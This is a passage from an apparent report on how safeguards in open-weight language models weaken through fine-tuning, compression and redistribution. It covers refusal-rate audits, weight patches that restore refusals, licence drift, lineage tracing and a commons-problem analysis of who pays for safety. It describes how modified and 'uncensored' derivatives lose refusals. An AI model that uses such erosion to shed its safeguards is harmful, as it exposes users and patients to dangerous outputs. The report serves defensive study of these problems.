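| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Mean of eight | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
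| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful dialogue | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard | Content filter | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Mean of four | | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

The mean safety loss of 4.9 points in the Llama family overstates the effect of fine-tuning. One of the eight models, Llama-3.2-1B, is the version from before Meta's instruction training, so it never had the official version's safeguards. Without it, the mean loss is about 3.1 points.

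Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct may also never have inherited the safeguards, because their makers appear to have started from the model before instruction training. On the audit's measure of how far weights have moved, both are 18.3% away from the official version, exactly as far as that earlier model, while none of the other five derivatives is more than 3.8% away. Those five lost only 0.9 points on average, with results ranging from 5.7 points worse to 6.2 points better. If the two derivatives did start from the earlier model, much of the Llama family's apparent loss came from the choice of starting point, and developers could have avoided it by downloading the official version, which is also free.

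The Qwen family had no safety loss on average, but results varied widely between models. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points, while a function-calling model gained 18.5. The function-calling model's score for answering harmless questions also fell by nearly 30 points, and a model that refuses almost everything will score well on a safety test. DynaGuard's low score on harmless requests probably doesn't indicate poor quality, since it is a filter and not a chatbot.

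In smaller checks on larger models, Han and Takahashi found that four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B were on average 1.4 points safer than their parent, while four of Qwen3.5-27B were 2.3 points less safe. In all four families, the coding derivative scored 3.1 to 13.5 points lower on safety than the official version. This fits the large losses that Seth and colleagues usually found after training on code, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

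These averages don't show how much safety a typical public derivative loses, because Han and Takahashi chose a varied set of well-documented models. Developers who write thorough model cards may be more careful than most, which would make the loss look smaller, but the deliberately unsafe models in the panel make it look larger. Every model in the audit also had the same background instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and an application without that instruction could behave worse.

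*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found mixed results when comparing 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' rate of safety violations was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only seven of the 14 had lower rates than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at four billion parameters but safer at 27 billion. A firm choosing a model to draft replies to patients therefore could not assume that a medical derivative was safer or less safe.

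### Why unstable tests discourage investment

Retesting a fine-tuned model gives less stable scores than a developer might hope. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each dataset. They made five passes through the data, saved the model after each pass, and repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training. Including the models trained on their own answers, this produced 150 saved models. The researchers tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Another language model judged whether each answer helped with the request.

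Fine-tuning on the original datasets always made the models substantially more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests between models trained on the same data with the same settings. Repeating the test on a single model also gave different scores, because models choose their words partly at random, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. The paper describes both parent models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction training, so the size of the increase may differ for models with more safety training to lose.

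Disagreement over what counts as a harmful answer adds to the uncertainty. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict of three language models to judge answers. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers they checked, and some replies that opened with an apology and a refusal were labelled as successful attacks. An "uncensored" derivative of Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8 points safer than its parent, so either its maker's changes did little or the tests failed to detect them. Results also depend on the benchmark. One medical model that Seth and colleagues made refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

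Variation between training runs makes it harder for a developer to justify spending on safeguards. Suppose a repair raises a model's average safety score by 4 points, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer compares one repaired model with one unrepaired model, the difference has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. The repaired model will score no higher than the unrepaired one about one time in six. Averaging five runs of each would reduce this to about one in sixty, but the developer would have to train ten models instead of two.

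The developer has to choose its spending s without seeing clearly how the expected harm H(s) responds. A manager who approves the money may see no improvement, and customers cannot easily tell whether a good test result reflects a safer product or luck. A less scrupulous developer can repeat the test and publish the best result. Noise in the tests is still a poor excuse for missing the largest losses, since almost any test would detect a fall of 64 points, like the one Seth and colleagues measured after training a small Llama model on code.

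### What upkeep costs

The computing needed to run standard safety tests on a small model costs little, and many of the tests and automated judges are free to download. Tests for a particular use cost more because someone who understands the field has to write them. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, which raised its decision-quality score from 0.341 to 0.524. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But it refused none of the prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, and 95.8% of its responses to them gave reasons based on protected characteristics such as sex or religion. The parent model also did poorly, refusing 8.3% of these prompts and giving biased reasons in 66.7% of its responses. Standard tests would have missed this serious problem both before and after fine-tuning.

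Developers can try to prevent the loss of safeguards by mixing safety examples into the training data. Training then minimises L_task + μL_safe, where L_task is the model's error on the new task, L_safe is its error on examples of appropriate refusals, and μ sets how much those examples count. Adding 1,000 safety examples to 10,000 customer-service transcripts of similar length would raise the computing cost by about a tenth, or $30 on a $300 job. Choosing the examples could easily cost more, because developers must avoid including so many refusals that the model learns to turn away ordinary customers.

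The closest evidence on how well this works is Seth and colleagues' comparison of methods that protect safety during fine-tuning. One of the best raised the refusal rate of the legal version of Llama-3.1-8B from 51.9% to 93.6%, above its parent's 80.3%, without lowering its score on legal questions. Several others barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, including Lisa, which alternates between safety examples and the developer's own data. These methods take hours of training and require the original fine-tuning data, so a firm that downloads someone else's derivative usually cannot use them.

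Such a firm can instead patch the finished model. Han and Takahashi designed a patch that works for a whole family of derivatives. They run the official parent on harmful and harmless prompts, measure how its internal activity differs between the two, and store a small change to the weights that strengthens this difference. Computing the main version takes one or two minutes on a single older Nvidia V100 chip. Anyone with a derivative of the same parent can then load the patch without retraining. Han and Takahashi believe the patches could also be misused, so they plan to release them in stages.

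These are the average changes, in points, when they applied the patch to existing derivatives:

| Family | Derivatives | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests | General | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

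On the small Llama models, the patch raised the mean safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official version's 55.8. It closed about 55% of the overall gap across the four scores, compared with about 36% in the small Qwen family. In every family the patched models refused more harmless requests, and the increase was greatest for the largest models. General ability barely recovered in the small families. Some models also got worse, including three of the eight Llama derivatives, which the mean of all four scores doesn't show.

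The safety gain of 8.5 points depends heavily on the judge. When Han and Takahashi dropped two models and recalculated the gain with one judge at a time, it was 12.1 points with the Qwen judge and −0.1 with each of the other two. The scoring prompts were not used to build the patch, but they came from the same benchmarks as the prompts that were, so the patch may work less well on other kinds of request.

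Han and Takahashi tested two earlier patches on the same eight Llama models and found different trade-offs. RESTA, which adds a set of weight differences associated with safety, improved safety by 5.9 points and slightly increased compliance with harmless questions. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, improved safety by 5.8 points but reduced compliance with harmless questions by 13.8 points.

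A patch that takes seconds to apply can still require careful testing. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, much as a firm might for an email assistant. Its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its medical knowledge hardly changed. They then repaired it with task arithmetic, the method that people also use to merge models:

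W_repaired = W_derivative + k(W_aligned − W_base)

Here W_aligned comes from a version of the parent with extra safety training, W_base comes from the parent without it, and k sets the strength of the patch. At k = 0.2, the patch took 2.9 seconds to apply and raised the refusal rate to 72.0% with almost no loss of medical knowledge. At full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the medical score dropped from about 50% to 20.7%. A firm that applied the patch without testing could have ended up with a less safe and less useful model than the unpatched one.

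Developers can share the cost of making a patch, but each has to test its own model. If a good patch for Llama-3.1-8B cost $20,000 to build and check, splitting that across the 3,353 fine-tunes and adapters in Han and Takahashi's survey would come to about $6 each. No single developer has much reason to pay the full $20,000, which is why public funding for shared repairs comes up in policy proposals. Testing whether the patch helps a particular derivative could cost far more than $6. Seth and colleagues say it is still unknown whether repairs survive further fine-tuning, so the next developer in a chain may have to test and patch the model again.

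## Redistribution, licences and lost provenance

Redistributors repackage or copy a model without giving it a new purpose. They may compress it for laptops, upload a copy to another account or registry (mirroring), or run it on their own servers for others to use. They have little reason to think they have made a new model, but they largely decide which of the publisher's safeguards and instructions reach the next person.

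### What each step carries along

One chain runs from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through bartowski's compressed file, to the firm whose application drafts replies to patients. Alibaba's release is a folder containing the weights, the licence, a model card and some small configuration files. The configuration files hold recommended settings, such as how randomly the model should choose its words, and the chat template, which is the pattern of labels that marks who wrote each message.

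A compressed GGUF file can hold both the weights and the chat template. The format also has fields for the licence and the parent model, but whoever makes the file can leave them blank. The model card stays on the web page, so an engineer at the firm who copies the file to a server may leave behind everything Alibaba wrote about the model's limits.

Mirroring a model doesn't change its weights. Careful people mirror the whole folder, while people in a hurry copy only the weights. In both cases the mirror doesn't update automatically, so if Alibaba later corrects the template or adds a warning to the model card, the mirror won't have the change until its owner updates it.

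With third-party hosting, users receive only the model's answers. The host chooses the settings and the degree of compression, and decides whether to show the licence and the model card. Users usually can't check any of this. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for companies that pay a vendor to fine-tune a model. If the vendor offers access only over the internet, the customer can't see whether the model, or a later update, descends from the one specified in their agreement.

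A host can also restore safeguards that a downloaded model lacks, by using the same filters and monitoring as a closed-model company. The patients could be safer if a careful host runs the model than if the firm runs a downloaded copy on its own server.

### How compression affects refusals

Tests of how quantized models behave suggest that moderate compression usually changes refusals only slightly, while extreme compression can badly damage them.

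*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports how often models responded safely to harmful English prompts before and after compression. Gemma-7B-Instruct did so 92.9% of the time at full precision and 92.4% to 93.7% of the time under four compression methods. One of these methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's figure from 83.3% to 80.6%, a change smaller than the standard deviation of about 3 points. A fifth method made 99.8% of Gemma's answers invalid.

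The choice of model can affect refusals more than compression does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused requests that violate medical ethics. At full precision the rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than compression caused in any single model. But two of the five refused substantially less often at 4-bit precision. The refusal rate of Meditron-7B, a medical model, fell from an already poor 10.2% to 7.3%.

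A firm can't rely on general quality tests to catch such losses. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions after 4-bit compression, but its refusals did not hold up as well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) makes the same point in its title. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that after 3-bit compression, models gave biased answers to 6–21% of the test items they had previously answered without bias, and that standard quality measures did not detect the change.

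A host can also compress a model's working memory, the record it keeps of the conversation so far, while leaving the weights alone. This saves hardware, and users have no obvious way to notice. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested the effect on 320 harmful requests. These are the percentages that five of the models refused:

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
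|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 |

Quantization down to 4 bits changed no model's refusal rate by more than 2.2 points. At 2 bits, all five models' refusal rates fell sharply, though some of the drop could come from models too damaged to write a coherent refusal. Llama refused more at 3 bits than uncompressed. *Silent Alarm* (2026), summarising earlier work on quantization, notes that compression usually makes models less safe but sometimes strengthens refusals.

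Responses to individual requests changed more than the averages suggest. Mistral-7B refused 114 of the 320 requests when uncompressed and 107 when compressed to 4 bits. But the 4-bit version complied with 23 of the original 114 and refused about 16 that the uncompressed version had answered. Some of this switching could be chance if the model picks its words partly at random. Still, a firm that cared about a few specific requests would have to test them on the version it runs.

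The quality of a compressed file can also depend on who made it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models could still define rare words after compression to GGUF. A common 4-bit setting preserved this ability in every file with at least a billion parameters except one redistributor's build of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 5%. The study warns that unusable 2-bit files can be released without any warning, and recommends a quick check with 100 common words. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) also covers non-working compressed models in public registries. A file that still writes fluently after losing some of its refusals is more dangerous than a completely broken one, which mostly wastes people's time because they notice and delete it.

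### Why redistribution makes release irreversible

Once several people hold copies of a model, the publisher can withdraw it only if all of them cooperate. Suppose ten people have public copies and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to delete theirs. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten copies disappear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If any copy stays public, anyone can copy it again. This calculation leaves out private copies, which the publisher can't count.

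The same obstacle can block corrections, even if nobody refuses them. A repair to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would not reach the firm's application if bartowski had moved on to another project and never compressed the repaired version.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies. The copies make up about 70% of the listed entries and would remain if every original disappeared.

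These counts are rough. 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword, which can miss models whose names and descriptions don't mention the change. A language model then sorted the results and rejected 30.3% of them as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgements, so its error rate is unknown. The counts also leave out models on other platforms.

### How licences try to bind later developers

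A licence lets people use a model on certain conditions. Some licences include use restrictions, which forbid particular purposes. These restrictions extend to later users only if the licence also has a pass-on clause, which requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to include the same terms.

Google's Gemma licence, as Laufer and colleagues quote it, prohibits uses such as "sexual chatbots" and requires people who share Gemma or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. If one firm fine-tunes Gemma and passes the result to a second, the second firm should receive Google's restrictions along with the weights, and should include them if it shares the model with a third.

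By contrast, the MIT licence lets people use, copy, modify, sublicense and sell the work for any purpose. They must keep its short notice with every copy, but the notice contains no restrictions on use. Apache-2.0, another popular permissive licence, is longer but also lets people use the model for any purpose. A publisher that chooses either licence has no contractual say over what derivatives are used for, from the first download onwards.

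If the first firm leaves out the Gemma agreement, it breaks its promise to Google, but the second firm may never learn of the restrictions. Google's claim against the second firm might then depend on whether copyright protects the weights. If copyright doesn't protect them, Google would have to rely on a contract that the second firm never accepted.

Even when licence terms survive redistribution, they do not physically prevent misuse, and someone planning a crime can ignore them. A company with lawyers, customers and assets to lose is more likely to comply, so use restrictions work better against careless or opportunistic uses than against determined misuse. They also inform honest developers. A firm that reads a ban on some medical use, for instance, learns that the publisher considered that use and decided against it.

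### How licences loosen down the family tree

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 cases in which a derivative could have inherited its parent's licence. The licence changed in 14.98% of them. If the chance of a change stayed at 15% in each generation, about 39% of great-grandchildren would have at least one licence change in their line.

Licence changes usually went in the same direction. For each pair among the 20 most common licences, Laufer and colleagues worked out which more often replaced the other. They then ordered the 20 from upstream to downstream to match as many of these directions as possible. The best ordering matched 132 of 140 directions and 84% of individual changes.

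The first eight licences in this ordering all carry restrictions. They are five versions of the Gemma and Llama licences, two from the OpenRAIL family, which restricts uses, and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Apache-2.0 and several other licences with few or no restrictions on use come in the second half. Another non-commercial licence and another OpenRAIL licence are exceptions because they come after Apache-2.0. But the Gemma licence, which comes first, changed most often to Apache-2.0 or MIT.

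A change of licence does not prove that a developer broke the parent model's terms. Replacing Apache-2.0 with MIT removes no restriction on use. Some developers may have separate permission from the publisher, and someone who uploads an adapter may intend the licence to cover only their own file. Others probably pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the parent's. It is harder to find an innocent legal explanation for releasing a complete derivative of Gemma under MIT, because MIT permits things that Google's agreement forbids.

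Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement. That is plausible, but they infer it from labels, which are weak evidence of how often publishers enforce their terms. The data would not show a publisher's private complaint that failed. A successful complaint might lead to the model's removal, and a later snapshot of the hub would then not include it.

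To enforce a licence, a publisher has to find the derivative, show that it descends from the publisher's model and identify the person behind the account. Showing descent is difficult if the uploader has left out the parent model's name or given a false one.

### How to establish a model's ancestry

Ogawa and colleagues point out that labels can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. An uploader may forget to name the parent or may name the wrong one, and a third party may upload the model again with less information. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider deliberate deception by a person who fine-tunes a stolen model and hides its origin, and by another who falsely claims that someone else's model descends from their own.

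An investigation of a suspected derivative can start by testing whether it is related to the supposed parent at all. An existing test gives both models the same prompts, measures how often they predict the same next word, and compares this with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, tried this test on 160 true pairs of ancestor and derivative and 2,400 false pairs. It found 146 of the true pairs and raised only one false alarm, for a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 91.25%.

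A false-alarm rate of one in 2,400 is excellent for checking a specific suspicion. But at that rate, searching 2.5 million models for derivatives of a single parent would produce about 1,000 false matches. An investigator could avoid many of these by first excluding models with a different architecture, but would still need further evidence before accusing the maker of any remaining match.

Relatedness alone does not show which of two models came first, so Li and colleagues compare them with a third model from the same family. When two developers independently fine-tune the same parent, their changes usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions. The directions from the parent to the two derivatives are therefore roughly at right angles, while the directions from either derivative to the parent and to the other derivative are more similar.

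Let ρ be the similarity between the two sets of changes, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, and let λ be the size of the first derivative's changes divided by the size of the second's. The similarity of the two directions is

from the parent: ρ

from the first derivative: (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

If the changes are equally large and unrelated, λ is 1 and ρ is 0, so the similarity is 0 measured from the parent and about 0.71 measured from the derivative. The method therefore picks the model with the lower similarity as the parent. It gives the wrong answer when ρ exceeds λ/2. If the first derivative changed only a tenth as much as the second, the method fails when the similarity between their changes exceeds 0.05.

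This method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of pairs from 176 language models in 16 families, compared with 50% for guessing. The test assumed that the two models were parent and child. Distinguishing such pairs from siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face, so some could be the kind of false label that an investigator wants to detect.

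This method requires the weights, which a customer of a hosted model does not have. Ogawa and colleagues developed one that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the training data, and later derivatives tend to inherit the increase. If one model shows an increase on maths answers and another on both maths and law, the likely order is the original model, then the maths model, then the one trained on both.

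With the original training examples, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time across 25 small family trees that the researchers had built. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had every model in each tree and knew which tasks the models had been trained on. The method also doesn't cover merged models, which have more than one parent. An error rate of about one in four may be tolerable for deciding what to investigate next, but it is far too high for settling a dispute over rights.

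People who want to hide a model's origin can make it harder to trace by deleting some of the model's weights or fine-tuning it several times. Shang and colleagues propose that a trusted authority compare the weights, using evidence from the original owner. Their method checks whether the knowledge a model appears to have gained and lost matches the change in its weights. They show that a true descendant will have such a match, but their theorem does not rule out a match in a model with a different parent.

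Without a reliable record of a model's ancestry, it is hard to tell who introduced a fault. Suppose the email assistant tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. An investigator can put the same question to the assistant, the compressed model and Alibaba's original. If all three give the dangerous answer, the fault probably came from the original. If only the assistant does, the investigator would look at the firm's instructions and settings. This comparison fails if bartowski's file was made from a different model than its label states.

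An incorrect ancestry can also make a developer appear to have removed safeguards that the model never had. This may have happened with the two Llama derivatives in Han and Takahashi's audit that appear to descend from the version before instruction training. Even a correct ancestry shows only where the weights came from, not what each person knew or what the law required of them.

### What hubs control

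Hubs such as Hugging Face can remove a model, restrict access to it and decide what labels appear on its page. After a release, they have more power over distribution than most publishers do, because one hub may hold both the original and thousands of its derivatives. But they cannot control files that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere.

Hugging Face lets publishers gate a model, so that people must log in, share contact details and accept conditions before downloading it. This gives the publisher a record of who agreed to its terms. But someone who downloads the model can upload a compressed copy without a gate, and the publisher will have no record of who downloads that copy.

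Hugging Face does not verify the parent models uploaders declare, although hubs are well placed to do so because they hold the weights. Li and colleagues' full evaluation of 176 language models took about eight hours on a single GPU. Comparing every new upload with every possible relative would take much more computation, but a hub could check only popular models or disputed claims. Whether hubs should be required to check is a policy question.

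Nvidia has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), the schedule had not changed by 4 December, and the plan is for Hugging Face to remain independent and not favour Nvidia's chips.

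The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the hub "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and to help improve its safety and model evaluation.

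Nvidia has also shared more than 500 models on the platform, including derivatives of other companies' models. If the sale goes through, a publisher that objects to one of those derivatives would have to complain to a hub that Nvidia owns.

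## Safeguards as a commons problem

Developers who share a hub also share things none of them owns, such as the public's trust in open-weight models. One careless developer can damage that trust for everyone while bearing only a small part of the loss. Economists and political scientists have long studied such situations as commons problems. Their theories offer one explanation of why downstream developers might spend too little on safeguards, but this explanation fits some harms much better than others.

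### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. Suppose 50 herdsmen use it, and one more cow would earn its owner $100 but cost the group $300 in lost grazing. The owner bears only $6 of that loss, so he gains $94 while the group as a whole loses $200. Every herdsman makes the same calculation and keeps adding cattle until the pasture is ruined.

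Hardin applied the same logic to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves the full cost of treating the waste and suffers only a fraction of the damage. He favoured private property for land and other things that people can fence, and laws or taxes for air and water. He described these laws and taxes as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

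Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, showed that Hardin's pasture was a special case because it had no rules. Most real commons have rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) mentions irrigation districts, fisheries, alpine pastures and forests, many of which local communities have managed for centuries. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) reports that Hardin narrowed his argument to the "unmanaged commons" in 1998.

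Ostrom identified eight design principles that long-lasting commons tend to follow. The resource and its users have clear boundaries, the rules suit local conditions, and the people affected by the rules have a say in them. Someone monitors the users and the resource, and penalties start small and grow with the offence. Disputes are easy to settle, the government respects the group's right to organise, and large systems have several layers of organisation. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, strangers who could not talk to each other badly overused a shared resource, but they did much better once they could talk, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises.

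### What open-model developers have in common

It is hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, and each person's use leaves less for others. It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, such as a weather forecast, but use does not deplete it. Model weights are closer to a public good. When bartowski downloaded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, everyone else could still use the whole file. If there is a commons here, it must be something other than the weights.

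Garrido-Merchán argues that open model weights belong to a commons even though copying doesn't deplete them, because curating, hosting and documenting them takes limited labour and equipment. This scarcity may help explain thin model cards, since a volunteer who spends an hour on one card can't spend it on another. But it doesn't explain why someone would release a model that harms strangers.

The shared reputation of open-weight models better fits the definition of a commons. Suppose a fine-tuned model tells a patient to take a lethal dose, and hospital managers who read about it stop buying any product built on open weights. The scandal uses up trust that other developers relied on, and no developer can keep the others from using it. If the hospitals' decision costs the industry $10 million in sales and the developer responsible has 0.1% of the market, that developer loses only $10,000.

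However, reputation is a commons only to the extent that buyers treat open-weight models as one group, and they may distinguish between developers. A firm known for careful testing could even gain customers from a rival's scandal, in which case reputation is partly private. Derivatives also often carry the original publisher's brand name, so Alibaba might suffer more from a bad Qwen derivative than an unrelated publisher would.

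Regulators' tolerance of open models is also a shared resource. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) notes that the European Union's AI Act partially exempts open models from its obligations. All qualifying developers benefit from this exemption, and all could lose it if a few bad incidents persuaded lawmakers to end it.

The last candidate is society's capacity to absorb harm, which resembles Hardin's river. Banks can investigate only so many frauds each day, and child-protection hotlines can review only so many images. Once they reach that limit, each additional case does more damage because nobody deals with it promptly. Zhou and Ianchenko call a shared stock of something unwanted a "negative commons", and the aim of governing one is to keep the stock small.

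Developers themselves lose something when reputation or tolerance runs out, so they have a selfish reason to agree on rules. But when society's capacity to absorb harm runs out, most of the victims are outsiders, who have no vote in any agreement developers reach.

### Who has enough at stake to invest

Suppose a safeguard costs c and saves the group an expected loss of L, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Developer i bears a share wᵢ of that loss. The group gains from the safeguard whenever L is greater than c, but a developer that considers only its own costs invests only if

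wᵢL > c

This is the earlier comparison between a developer's own losses and society's, reduced to a single yes-or-no decision.

Suppose a safeguard prevents a total loss L of 100 and has a cost c of 10. A publisher that bears 0.4 of the loss saves itself 40 by spending 10, so it invests. A small developer that bears 0.001 of the loss would save itself only 0.1, so it doesn't. Either safeguard would leave the group better off by 90.

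With these figures, a developer invests only if it bears more than a tenth of the loss. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so no more than nine developers can meet this condition, however large the group is. If a group has one publisher with a share of 0.4 and 600 small developers with shares of 0.001 each, only the publisher invests. If each safeguard prevents a separate loss of 100, the group gains 90, but it would gain 54,090 if everyone invested.

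The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives clean air as an example of the same difficulty, because one person who pollutes less doesn't improve the air enough for anyone to notice. A modest change in incentives won't overcome it, since the small developer's share would have to rise more than a hundredfold to cover the safeguard's cost, or the cost would have to fall from 10 to less than 0.1. Fines and lawsuits can raise the share, while free tools and shared repairs can lower the cost.

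### Why the largest member pays the most

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people in a large group will not act in their common interest without compulsion or some other special inducement. Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made an exception for small groups. A group may also get some of a public good if one member has enough at stake to pay for it alone, as the publisher does in the example. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls the typical result the "exploitation of the great by the small".

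Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to military alliances and other international organisations. They concluded that members would provide too little in total and that larger members would pay more than their proportional share, and they supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. The publisher in the example is like a large ally because it bears 40% of the losses but pays for all the safeguards.

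Real publishers fit this theory only loosely. OpenAI paid to test hostile modifications of gpt-oss, as Olson might have predicted, but several other large publishers documented far less. Publishers that spend heavily may also have reasons unrelated to their share of the loss, such as more skilled staff or closer attention from regulators. If a publisher receives a share of downstream revenue, its stake depends on the terms it negotiates.

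A developer can also have many users but little at stake. For example, lmstudio-community repackages other people's models, and its files reach more people than those of most publishers. If one of these files harmed someone, news reports might well name the original publisher instead, so lmstudio-community's share of the loss could be tiny.

### How individual efforts combine

The example assumed that each safeguard prevents a separate loss. In practice, the value of one developer's effort often depends on what others do. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two alternatives, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three to the reliability of computer systems.

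| Rule | Protection depends on | Example with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | Many developers test the same model and report the faults they find |
| Best shot | The single greatest effort | One good repair works for a whole family of derivatives |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | A chat template reaches the final user only if every redistributor keeps it |

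In Varian's model, vᵢ is the value of a working system to developer i, cᵢ is the cost of a unit of its effort, and P(X) is the probability that the system works when total effort is X. Under total effort, each developer wants the group to keep going until

vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ

where P′(X) is the gain in reliability from a little more effort. The developer with the highest ratio of value to cost wants the most effort. Once it has supplied that much, nobody else has a reason to add any, so it does all the work. The result is the same under best shot.

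This can leave downstream firms to work around a fault that the publisher could fix at a lower total cost. If a hundred firms each spend $1,000 working around a fault that the publisher could fix for $5,000, together they spend $95,000 more than the fix would have cost. The publisher may still leave the fault alone if the fault costs it less than $5,000.

Weakest-link problems encourage more cooperation because anyone who cuts their own effort reduces the protection they receive. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less when its level depends on the smallest contribution (weakest link) than when it depends on total effort, and more when it depends on the largest contribution (best shot). Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with participants who moved in turn in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly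 supported the theory.

The order of decisions also matters, since a publisher acts before the firms that use its model. Varian shows that when reliability depends on the sum of developers' efforts, having them decide in turn never makes the system more reliable than having them decide simultaneously, and can make it less reliable.

For example, suppose a product works with probability P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the total effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. A working product is worth 40 to the publisher and 10 to a downstream firm. If they decide simultaneously, the publisher supplies about 3.7 units, the firm supplies nothing, and the product fails 2.5% of the time. If the publisher moves first, it can supply nothing and leave the firm to supply about 2.3 units, the amount that maximizes the firm's own payoff. The product then fails 10% of the time, but the publisher's payoff rises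 from 35.3 to 36.0.

The publisher would do the work itself if the product were worth only 2 to the firm, because half of all products would otherwise fail. So a publisher may do less when its downstream developers are competent and have a lot to lose. The example assumes that either party can do the same work, which isn't true of every safeguard. Only the publisher can filter the original training data, for instance, and only the firm knows exactly how patients will use its application.

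### Misuse and the least protected copy

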